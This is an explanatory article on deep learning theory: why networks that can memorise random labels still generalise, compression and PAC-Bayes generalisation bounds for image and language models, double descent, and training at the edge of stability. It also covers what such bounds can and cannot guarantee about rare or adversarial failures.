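# Deep learning's gap between performance and theory, and what it means for prediction and safety guarantees

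## Explaining, predicting and guaranteeing what a neural network does

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. It produces neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers on examples until the function does something useful, such as naming the animal in a photograph or continuing a sentence. Researchers write the tuning procedure rather than the rules for, say, recognising a dog, and the resulting function often performs better than any that people have written by hand.

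Deep learning theory has lagged behind performance. Even *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concedes that people still train networks with methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. How much this matters depends on whether a theory is meant to explain why a network works, predict what the next one will do, or guarantee limits on what a network can do wrong.

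### What training is

A deep learning system consists of an architecture, data, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function, a long chain of simple steps. These are mostly multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear operations in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers that the steps multiply by and add are called parameters, or weights, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of them. The data are examples, which typically pair an input with the desired output. The objective is a formula that scores the network's outputs on the data. This score is called the loss, and lower is better. For a language model, which is a network that continues text, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The learning rule uses the loss to change the parameters.

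The basic learning rule is gradient descent, and one update looks like this:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The minus sign means that each parameter changes in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the step.

The simplest case is a network with one parameter w that multiplies its input by w. Suppose the data contain one example, with input 2 and correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error. With w = 1 the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, and with a learning rate of η = 0.05 the update moves w to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. Further updates bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero. Training a real network starts from random parameters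 and updates billions of them at once in the same way, over many thousands of steps, usually using a small batch of the data at each step.

The learning rate, the number of layers and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that people choose and gradient descent does not adjust. They matter a good deal. With a learning rate of η = 0.3 in the example above, the first step would move w to 5.8, farther from 3 than where it began, and the loss would rise to 31.36.

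A low loss on the training data proves little by itself, because a network could store the examples. Researchers therefore set some examples aside as test data and score the trained network on them. A network generalises if it performs well on examples that were not used in training.

### Why success can outrun explanation

Test scores also let a method spread before anyone understands it. In the procedure Moritz Hardt describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the data is split into a training set and a test set, developers may do anything they like with the training set, and their models compete for the best ranking on the test set. A benchmark is a public contest of this kind, and entrants don't have to explain why their models do well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase, the "iron rule" of machine learning, for the principle that the case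 for a new algorithm rests largely on its beating the best earlier score.

The benchmarks themselves had little theory behind them. Statisticians advised keeping test data under lock and key; machine learning researchers put them on the internet and reused them for years, which ought to have spoiled them. Hardt's evidence that they survived is that rankings hold up. Models line up in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era architectures on a deliberately messy collection of web images, the order was again the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. So a benchmark can tell an engineer which of two methods to adopt and still be a poor guide to how often the adopted one will fail in use. (For language models even the rankings are shakier,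 Hardt adds, because nobody outside can be sure which test questions were in the training text.)

Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because they are opaque. Outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial model, but whoever holds one can read every weight in it and record every intermediate value and every gradient during training. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) draws a comparison with physics. A physicist's equations describe a material object and may misdescribe it, whereas a neural network is its mathematics and code, so its exact description is already available. That description is no use to a human reader, because a hundred billion weights would take about 3,200 years to read at one per second, and a single weight means almost nothing apart from the others. There is also no shorter description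 to check the weights against. People resorted to training because nobody can write a formula that, for example, separates cats from dogs by pixel values.

The gap between deep learning's performance and its theory shapes how research proceeds. Nguyen observes that researchers mostly start from a result they can reproduce and explore outwards from it, so discoveries usually come from experiments and seldom confirm a forecast. The regularities they find are real, but most hold only in settings close to the one where they were found. Deep learning has few laws with a reach like that of gravity, which explains both how objects fall on the ground and how the Moon stays in orbit.

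### Three questions, and how a bridge answers them

An explanation is an account of why a result occurs, a prediction is a correct statement of the result beforehand, and a guarantee is a justified bound on what can occur under stated conditions. Having one does not imply having the others. Kepler's laws could be used to predict the positions of planets most of a century before Newton explained the laws. Mechanics explains every bounce of a die, but nobody can predict the throw. A fuse limits the current in a circuit whatever the appliance plugged into it does, so the electrician who fits the fuse doesn't need to know how the appliance works.

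In ordinary engineering, explanation, prediction and guarantee are so closely connected that they are hard to tell apart. Suppose a steel rod helps to hold up a footbridge. Laboratory tests show that the steel begins to stretch permanently at 250 newtons per square millimetre, so a rod with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres should take 250,000 newtons. Using the laws of statics, the engineer calculates that a deck packed with people puts 100,000 newtons on the rod. That leaves a safety factor of 2.5 to allow for flaws in the steel, errors in the assumed crowd load and some rust. The guarantee holds only within stated limits on weight and temperature, and only if the bridge is inspected on schedule.

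Engineers can predict when a steel rod will give way because this depends on stress, the force per unit area. They can therefore apply the results of a test on a small sample to a large rod and express the safety margin in terms of stress. They did not need a complete explanation of why steel yields, and built with it for decades before physicists explained, in the 1930s, how defects in metal crystals let the metal yield. No one has yet found a quantity that plays the same role for large neural networks. A test score measures performance on samples, but no established law extends that result to other kinds of input or to a model ten times the size, and there is no agreed definition of a safety factor for a network.

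### Average-case and worst-case claims

The rod's guarantee is a worst-case claim because it covers every crowd within the weight limit. For a network, a worst-case claim is that the output meets some condition for every input in a given set, and one counterexample refutes it, however rare. A test score estimates how a network does on average over inputs like those in the test set. It therefore supports an average-case claim, that the expected error for inputs drawn from a given distribution is below some figure.

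Average performance is what matters for many uses, such as recommending films, where an occasional error does little harm. Safety often depends on rare failures too. A model that fails badly on one request in 10,000 has an excellent average, but at ten million requests a day it fails badly a thousand times a day. If one such failure can wipe a hospital's records, the average is the wrong measure. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for inputs that cause failures rather than drawing them from the test distribution, so the rarity of a failure offers no protection once they find it. A change in circumstances can also make inputs that were rare in testing common in use.

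Testing alone cannot show how a language model behaves on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible inputs just twenty tokens long, so a claim about all of them needs an argument that covers the untested ones. A proof about a set of inputs applies only to that set, so it does not show that the model is safe if the set leaves out the dangerous inputs.

The older mathematical theory of learning gave end-to-end guarantees, but only for simple models. Neural networks train and generalise better than that theory can guarantee or explain. The newer work that Simon and colleagues call "learning mechanics" prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, as much of physics does. They also hope it will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. It may well help, if only because a technology that nobody can describe clearly is hard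 to regulate. But even a completely successful theory of typical behaviour might not provide worst-case guarantees.

### The alchemy dispute

Researchers have argued publicly about this since at least December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time award for an earlier paper at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. "Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi told the audience, as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that the field had accumulated techniques that worked well but that hardly anyone understood. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training.

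*An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017) explains that the word "alchemy" was not meant as an insult, and that "rigour" meant better experiments more than further theorems. It calls for controlled experiments like those in physics, in place of "trying things until they work". In its best example, practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent, or a close relative of it, can train them. After years of this, a method that lowers the training loss faster can do worse on test data, because practitioners have selected networks that suit the older method. An explanation that treats each component separately will miss this interaction between architecture and learning rule.

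Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought the charge both insulting and wrong. His reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, argues that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared criticising engineers for this to blaming James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the theorist of heat engines. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the field had once dropped neural networks for more than ten years when they lacked proofs that their training would converge, in favour of methods that had stronger theory but performed worse.

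LeCun has the stronger historical argument. Quanta Magazine (2021) gives the same account of the steam engine, in which the laws of thermodynamics emerged only after a long and confused period of tinkering. A critic in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* objects that such engineering rested on natural science that people already understood, which is hard to reconcile with the early steam engine. But he also makes a good comparison with dams. Engineers can build a dam of any size because the theory covers every size, and he denies that this is true of large language models.

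The steam engine precedent shows that theory can come late, but not that it is safe to rely on a technology in the meantime. Boilers kept bursting long after Carnot published in 1824, because a theory of how much work heat can do doesn't predict when an iron plate will split. Rahimi raised a similar safety concern about machine learning in a passage that Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reprints. He wrote that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing, but that people were by then building systems that govern health care and civil debate. LeCun's reply defends adopting methods that nobody can yet explain, but doesn't settle what anyone should have to show before relying on them.

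Nearly nine years later, hardly anyone disputes that the gap exists. Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine and the aeroplane in support of LeCun's position, but also write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They argue that this is changing and give examples from practice. Engineers can now find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one, because theorists worked out how such settings should scale with width. The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well on real ones. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated for any theory by saying that partial theories of the parts are already useful. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, is less satisfied with how the work is going, and describes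 a field split between engineering aimed at better scores and theorems about idealised networks that seldom yield a testable statement about real ones. He recommends experiments that test whether a proposed mechanism has detectable effects in a modern network, which is close to what Recht and Rahimi asked for.

The current disagreement is more about time. In a *Science* editorial of June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, warned of a "narrowing window" for understanding AI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI now advances fast enough to outpace people's understanding of it, in part because AI systems have begun to design and refine other AI systems. Simon and colleagues find it encouraging that major sciences have usually taken several decades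 to develop. But that pace may be too slow if the systems change every few months, unless what theorists learn from one generation of networks also holds for the next. Some evidence suggests it might, since networks with different architectures and training data often develop similar internal representations. However, the degree of similarity depends on how it is measured, and Simon and colleagues list the question among their open problems.

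## Networks that can memorise random labels and still generalise

Until about 2016, the usual explanation for why a trained model works on new data was that the model is too simple to have memorised the old data. A straight line cannot pass through a hundred scattered points, so if one fits them all closely, the points probably follow a linear trend, and the next point probably will too. Statistical learning theory makes this reasoning precise in generalisation bounds, which are theorems that put an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the amount by which a model's error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on its training data. In the classical bounds, this limit shrinks with more training data and grows with the complexity of the models that training can choose from.

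Neural networks were an awkward case because they often have many more parameters than training examples. Many theorists expected to find that something about the architecture or the training kept them simple anyway. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked whether anything stops a network from memorising, and found that very little does. (Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht are among the co-authors.)

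### The random-label experiments

The main experiment used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The researchers replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck". They then trained several standard networks without changing any settings. No relationship between pictures and labels remained to learn, but the networks fitted the labels anyway:

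| Network | Parameters (millions) | True labels: training / test accuracy (%) | Random labels: training / test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 100 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

Networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on test data. Memorising those labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor compared with learning the true ones.

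The networks also reached zero training error when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image in a different order, or replaced the images with random noise. The Inception network began to fit noise images sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ from one another more than, say, two photographs of frogs do. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks were learning the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the random ones.

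The result also held on a larger dataset, ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When these photographs were given random labels, a network called Inception V3 learned 95.2% of them, even though its settings had not been adjusted for the task.

One possible defence was regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation supplies altered copies of the images, such as crops. On ImageNet with the true labels, using all three raised Inception V3's accuracy on test images from 59.80% to 77.84%. But 59.80% is far above the 0.1% that guessing would give, so the network generalises without them. These methods also don't reliably prevent memorising. With dropout and weight decay on, the same network still fitted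 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

### Why a useful measure of complexity must depend on the data

The small Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Both runs used the same architecture, images, learning rule and settings. A complexity measure that depends only on these has the same value for both runs, so any bound built on it sets the same limit on both gaps. That limit must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels, which makes it too loose to be useful for the network trained on true labels.

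The classical measures fail in this way. The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is how well the best model in the class can match random plus and minus signs, which is almost what the random-label experiment tests. Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm, namely how much swapping one training example can change the trained model. Its definition ignores the labels, so it too is the same for both runs.

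*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we cannot account for generalisation by saying that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple subset of the networks that an architecture can express. If the subset were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too. Test error on random labels has to be high, so training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

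### A bound for a finite set of models

The simplest generalisation bound shows what has to change. Suppose that training picks a model from a finite set H, which someone fixed before looking at the data, and that the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as future data. For a single model chosen in advance, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) says that the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training chooses its model after seeing the data, so the limit has to hold for all the models at once. The chance that at least one of the |H| models has a gap larger than ε is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of error δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

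gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each, or 52.8 million bits. There are 2^52,800,000 such networks, so ln|H| is about 36.6 million. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the fraction under the root is about 366 and the limit is about 19. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, a limit of 19 rules out no possible error rate, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

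Suppose someone can compress the trained network into a file of 10,000 bits, using a code chosen before training. There are 2^10,000 such files, so ln|H| is about 6,931 regardless of how many parameters the network has, and the limit falls to about 0.26. If the compressed network makes no mistakes on the training images, then with 95% confidence its error on new ones is at most 26%, compared with 90% for guessing.

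The same arithmetic distinguishes true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and anyone with the images can recover all the labels from a network that memorised them. Such a network can therefore almost never be compressed much below 166,000 bits, and at that size the limit is about 1.07, which is again vacuous. Compressed size depends on what the network learned, so the objection to the classical measures does not apply to it.

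Theorists still use the finite-set formula. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) applies it to language models by counting the ways to choose a few concepts from a large pool, rather than counting the possible settings of the weights.

### Uniform convergence and the mirrored dataset

A uniform convergence bound holds for every model in a set at once. After 2016, many theorists kept using these bounds but tried to shrink the set, for instance to networks whose weights end training close to their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found two problems with this approach in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

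One came from experiments. They trained five-layer networks on growing samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test error fell with the number of examples, roughly as n^−0.43. But with more examples the weights also moved farther from their starting values, and two prominent bounds, which contain such distances, rose at least as fast as n^0.68. More data made the network better and its guarantee worse. (This was with a batch size of one; larger batches gave better-behaved bounds.)

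The other problem is that shrinking the set sometimes provably cannot help. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, each input combines a short signal that determines the class with random noise that has far more coordinates than there are training examples. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the class. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. With their numbers, the signal then contributes 4 towards the correct answer on every input. On a training example the noise contributes about 32 more, because the weights now contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new input the noise is unrelated to the weights and contributes almost nothing, so the classifier gets nearly all new inputs right.

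If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label unchanged, the noise contributes about −32, the total is −28, and the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. But positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed dataset was as likely to be drawn as the real one.

This breaks uniform convergence, which requires every model's error on every dataset to be close to its true error, except on a small fraction of unlucky datasets. The same datasets must be excluded for every model. Excluding one dataset from each mirrored pair would remove half of all possible datasets, but the theorem permits excluding at most a quarter. The remaining datasets therefore always include some classifier's mirrored dataset, and the best possible bound of this kind is close to 1, even for a set containing only classifiers with almost no test error.

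Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer neural network that had learned to separate points on two concentric spheres. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small irregularities around the training points, where new data seldom falls. Their proof does not cover training with explicit regularisation. It also does not rule out good bounds on a modified model. For example, a good bound is easy to prove once the noise weights are deleted from the linear classifier, but it applies only to the modified classifier.

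### Double descent

Textbooks also taught that a model can have too many parameters. As parameters increase, test error first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because the model begins to fit noise. In many systems, however, test error falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data exactly, a phenomenon called double descent. It became widely known in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to at least 1989.

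Ordinary linear regression is enough to produce it. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with d independent Gaussian features, and the labels contain random noise with a variance of 1. The expected squared error that this noise adds to predictions on new inputs is d/(99 − d) when d is below 99, and 100/(d − 101) when d is above 101:

| Number of features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
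|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by label noise | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When the number of features equals the number of examples, only one set of weights fits the data. Those weights must also fit the noise, so they are usually large and nearly cancel one another on the training examples but not on other inputs. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. For example, if the only training example has features (1, 2) and target 5, the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit it. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the example's features to the weights, so gradient descent moves from (0, 0) in the direction of (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2). As the number of features grows, the fitted noise spreads over more weights and causes less error on new inputs.

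The table leaves out the signal, which accounts for the first descent because a model with too few features misses part of the pattern. Whether the second descent ends lower than the first depends on how closely the extra features are related to the target. In Wilson's version, every feature is a noisy copy of the target, so each added feature helps, and the curve resembles that of an image network as its layers widen.

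Small weights do not fully explain why a model generalises. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm model (the norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights) and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

### Wilson's reply

Linear regression shows double descent, which supports Wilson's wider argument that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. If the data lie on a line, the fitted polynomial is a line, because using the higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers and fits the noise exactly. It can both memorise and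 generalise, like the networks in the random-label experiments, and its behaviour is easy to explain. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can express almost anything but favours simple solutions.

The matching theory assigns each model h a weight P(h), called its prior, before training. The priors add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the bound. Equal priors give the finite-set formula, while a prior that halves with every extra bit in a model's description gives the compression bound. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend this to a probability distribution over models. If many nearby settings of the network's weights work equally well, the distribution can include them all, so the description need not specify every weight to full precision.

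This theory can distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, which the classical measures could not do. Wilson cites 2017 work by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, whose PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST were non-vacuous for true labels and vacuous for random ones. He also cites a 2022 result that bounds the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%.

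Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. Compressed size is one, so Wilson is right on that point. But a compression bound takes the compressed size as an input. Someone has to train the network, compress it and measure the file before the bound yields a number, so it does not tell an engineer in advance which network will generalise. Nor does it explain why training finds compressible networks at all. Wilson's partial answer is that simple solutions fill far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so almost any search will land on one. In support he cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the loss happened to be low, and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. Why larger networks favour simplicity more strongly is, he says, an open question.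 He also counts the way networks learn useful internal representations among the things that still set them apart. (Delayed generalisation, in which a network memorises its data long before it generalises, lies outside his argument.)

### Bounds for language models

Generalisation bounds are harder to prove for language models than for image classifiers. The tokens in a document depend on one another, and the loss has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues handled the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example. They capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. They also restricted training to a small random subspace of the possible weights so that the trained model would compress well.

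The result was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but it only narrowly beat random guessing. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the upper bound on the share of next tokens the model gets wrong was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The restricted model also performed much worse than a normally trained one. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound on the normally trained model's loss was 70.76 bits per token, far above the 15.62 that random guessing would give.

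A year later Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens as data points. This increased the number of data points, n, enough for them to bound models that people actually used, after rounding each weight to two bits. The upper bound on next-token error was 47.5% for Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. It was 58.26% for the 70-billion-parameter version, because the file grows with the number of parameters even if the extra ones hold little information. Counting tokens also weakens the guarantee, which covers only fresh draws of the next token in contexts that occur in the data.

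Bounds can tighten as models grow. In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues found a slightly lower upper bound on the loss for a GPT-2 model with 849 million parameters (12.01 bits per token) than for one with 124 million (12.12). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives bounds that improve with size for models whose size and training data together make the best use of a computing budget. As these models grow, their ratio of parameters to training tokens stays roughly constant, while their loss varies less from token to token and rounding their weights does less damage.

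*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, and these bounds also tighten with scale. The method encodes a model's training instead of its weights. A student model proposes texts, a stronger teacher model selects one, and the student trains on it. The code records only which proposal the teacher selected, which takes few bits when the two models make similar predictions. Anyone with the code, the starting model and the random seed could regenerate the proposals and repeat the training. The code takes about one bit per parameter for compute-optimal models. The guarantee applies to the student, which follows the teacher closely but is a different model.

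*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models that train further on problems with checkable answers, and compresses only the change that this training makes to the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also extends the approach, by deriving a bound from how quickly a model learns, as measured by the loss it accumulates during training in excess of its final loss.

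A held-out test is a simpler way to certify one finished model and usually gives a tighter bound. But *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) points out that a test-based bound is the same for a 1,000-bit add-on to a model as for a million-bit add-on with the same score, so it doesn't show what role simplicity plays in generalisation.

### What a tight bound leaves out

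Even a perfectly tight bound of this kind limits only the average of a chosen loss over inputs from the same source as the training data. For language models, that loss has mostly been next-token error, and a model can predict text very well and still give dangerous advice. Lotfi and colleagues warn that generalisation bounds may not capture some aspects of a model, such as its biases.

Rare failures would still be hard to rule out if harm were measured directly. Suppose that people check a model's responses to its training prompts and find none harmful, and that the model compresses to 10,000 bits. Certifying a harm rate below one in 10,000 would take about 350 billion checked responses under the finite-set formula, or about 70 million under a sharper formula for models with no training errors. For a model with a billion parameters, at one bit per parameter, the sharper formula gives about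 seven trillion.

The bound also stops applying when the source of the inputs changes or an attacker chooses them. The linear classifier with the noisy inputs, for instance, has an average error close to zero, yet anyone with its training data can construct a dataset on which it gets every example wrong.

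## Why training works beyond the textbook limit on step size

Generalisation bounds start from a network that has already reached a low training loss, and they don't explain why gradient descent gets it there. The textbook explanation requires the step size (or learning rate) to stay below a limit that depends on how sharply the loss curves. But neural networks gradually reach and cross this limit during training, and they continue to learn.

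### The limit on a quadratic

The limit comes from the simplest curved loss, a parabola. Suppose the loss is L(x) = ½a(x − x*)², where x is the only parameter, x* is its best value and a is the curvature. The slope is a(x − x*), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(new) − x* = (1 − ηa) × (x(old) − x*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature must be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If the curvature is 15, the factor is −0.5, and an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. The parameter overshoots every time but gets closer to its target. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, reaching about 58 after ten steps. The one-parameter network in the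 first section moved away from its target at a learning rate of 0.3 for the same reason. Its loss has a curvature of 8, so the learning rate had to be below 0.25.

The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions. Near any point, a quadratic approximation to the loss splits into separate parabolas along perpendicular directions. These directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues. The largest curvature is called the sharpness. If it exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, the parameters should oscillate by growing amounts along the direction of largest curvature, however small the curvature is in other directions.

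The descent lemma, a standard result, turns this into a guarantee. As *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) states it, if the sharpness never exceeds some value ℓ, every step lowers the loss by at least ½η(2 − ηℓ) times the squared length of the gradient. With η = 0.1 and ℓ = 15, the guaranteed decrease is 0.025 times the squared length. With ℓ = 25, the expression is negative, and the lemma no longer guarantees that the loss will fall.

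### Training at the edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness of networks as they trained with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training data. In one experiment, a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. The sharpness climbed until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew, as the quadratic approximation predicts. The loss spiked about 215 steps later.

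After that, training did not diverge, contrary to the quadratic prediction. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long stretches despite jumping up and down in the short term. The researchers named the initial climb "progressive sharpening" and the later regime the "edge of stability".

The researchers found the same pattern in convolutional image networks and in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The pattern also held with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. The most common form of momentum raises the limit on a quadratic to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off at that value. In another test, they cut the learning rate in the middle of training, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started climbing again and stopped near 300, so the learning rate had been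 holding it down.

Staying below the limit is possible but very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image network, in a way that imitates infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, ordinary gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, training finished in 329 steps. Textbooks also advise resetting the learning rate at every step to one divided by the current sharpness, but this did worse than a fixed rate that often made the loss go up.

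The descent lemma is still true, but its condition fails at any learning rate a practitioner would consider for such networks. With the small batches engineers normally use, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value anyone can calculate from the learning rate, although larger learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower.

### How oscillation lowers the curvature

The quadratic approximation treats the curvature as fixed. In a real network it varies from place to place, and a loss with two parameters is enough to show why that matters:

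L(x, s) = ½sx² − ½s

This loss is shaped like a valley. The parameter x is the position across the valley, and s is both the position along it and the curvature of its walls. The term −½s makes the loss fall as s grows, which imitates progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent makes these updates:

x(new) = (1 − 0.1s) × x

s(new) = s + 0.05 × (1 − x²)

Near the valley floor x is close to zero, so s rises by about 0.05 per step. Once s passes 20, the factor in the first line goes below −1, and x alternates between the two walls in growing swings. But x² is positive on both walls, so a large swing in either direction pushes s down. At x = 2 or x = −2, s falls by 0.15 per step. When s drops below 20, the swings shrink, and s can climb again. The two effects balance exactly when s is 20 and x alternates between 1 and −1.

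Damian and colleagues showed that this feedback is a general property of gradient descent. If the parameters are a distance x from the middle of the oscillation, the gradient there contains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, so every step slightly lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. This term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which standard analyses leave out. The resulting equations match the predator–prey model in ecology, with excess sharpness making the oscillation grow and the oscillation then reducing the excess. Damian and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path it would follow if the sharpness were not allowed to exceed 2/η.

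The analysis assumes that progressive sharpening happens and that only one direction is unstable. In practice, several directions usually become unstable together, and their oscillations interact in complicated, often chaotic ways.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, got round the chaos by giving up on individual swings. They derived an equation for the path that remains after averaging the swings out. Over a short period the swings to one side cancel those to the other, so the average displacement is zero. The average squared displacement, σ², is not zero, and it multiplies the extra term that lowers the sharpness. With w for the averaged parameters and S for the sharpness, the path follows

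dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This leaves σ² unknown. The researchers fixed it by using the experimental finding that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the downward push on the sharpness cancel the upward one:

σ² = 2 × (−∇L · ∇S) / ‖∇S‖²

In the valley example, this formula gives σ² = 1, which matches x alternating between 1 and −1. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and the same reasoning determines it. The resulting smooth path is called a central flow.

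A central flow makes three testable predictions: where the parameters go in the long run, how widely they oscillate in each unstable direction, and the smoothed curve of the training loss. The measured loss is higher than the loss on the central flow because the oscillating parameters are mostly on the valley walls. With one unstable direction, the difference is σ²/η, or 10 in the valley example. The loss on the central flow never rises, even when the measured loss fluctuates, so it tracks the underlying progress of training. The learning rate sets both the speed of travel and the ceiling on the curvature.

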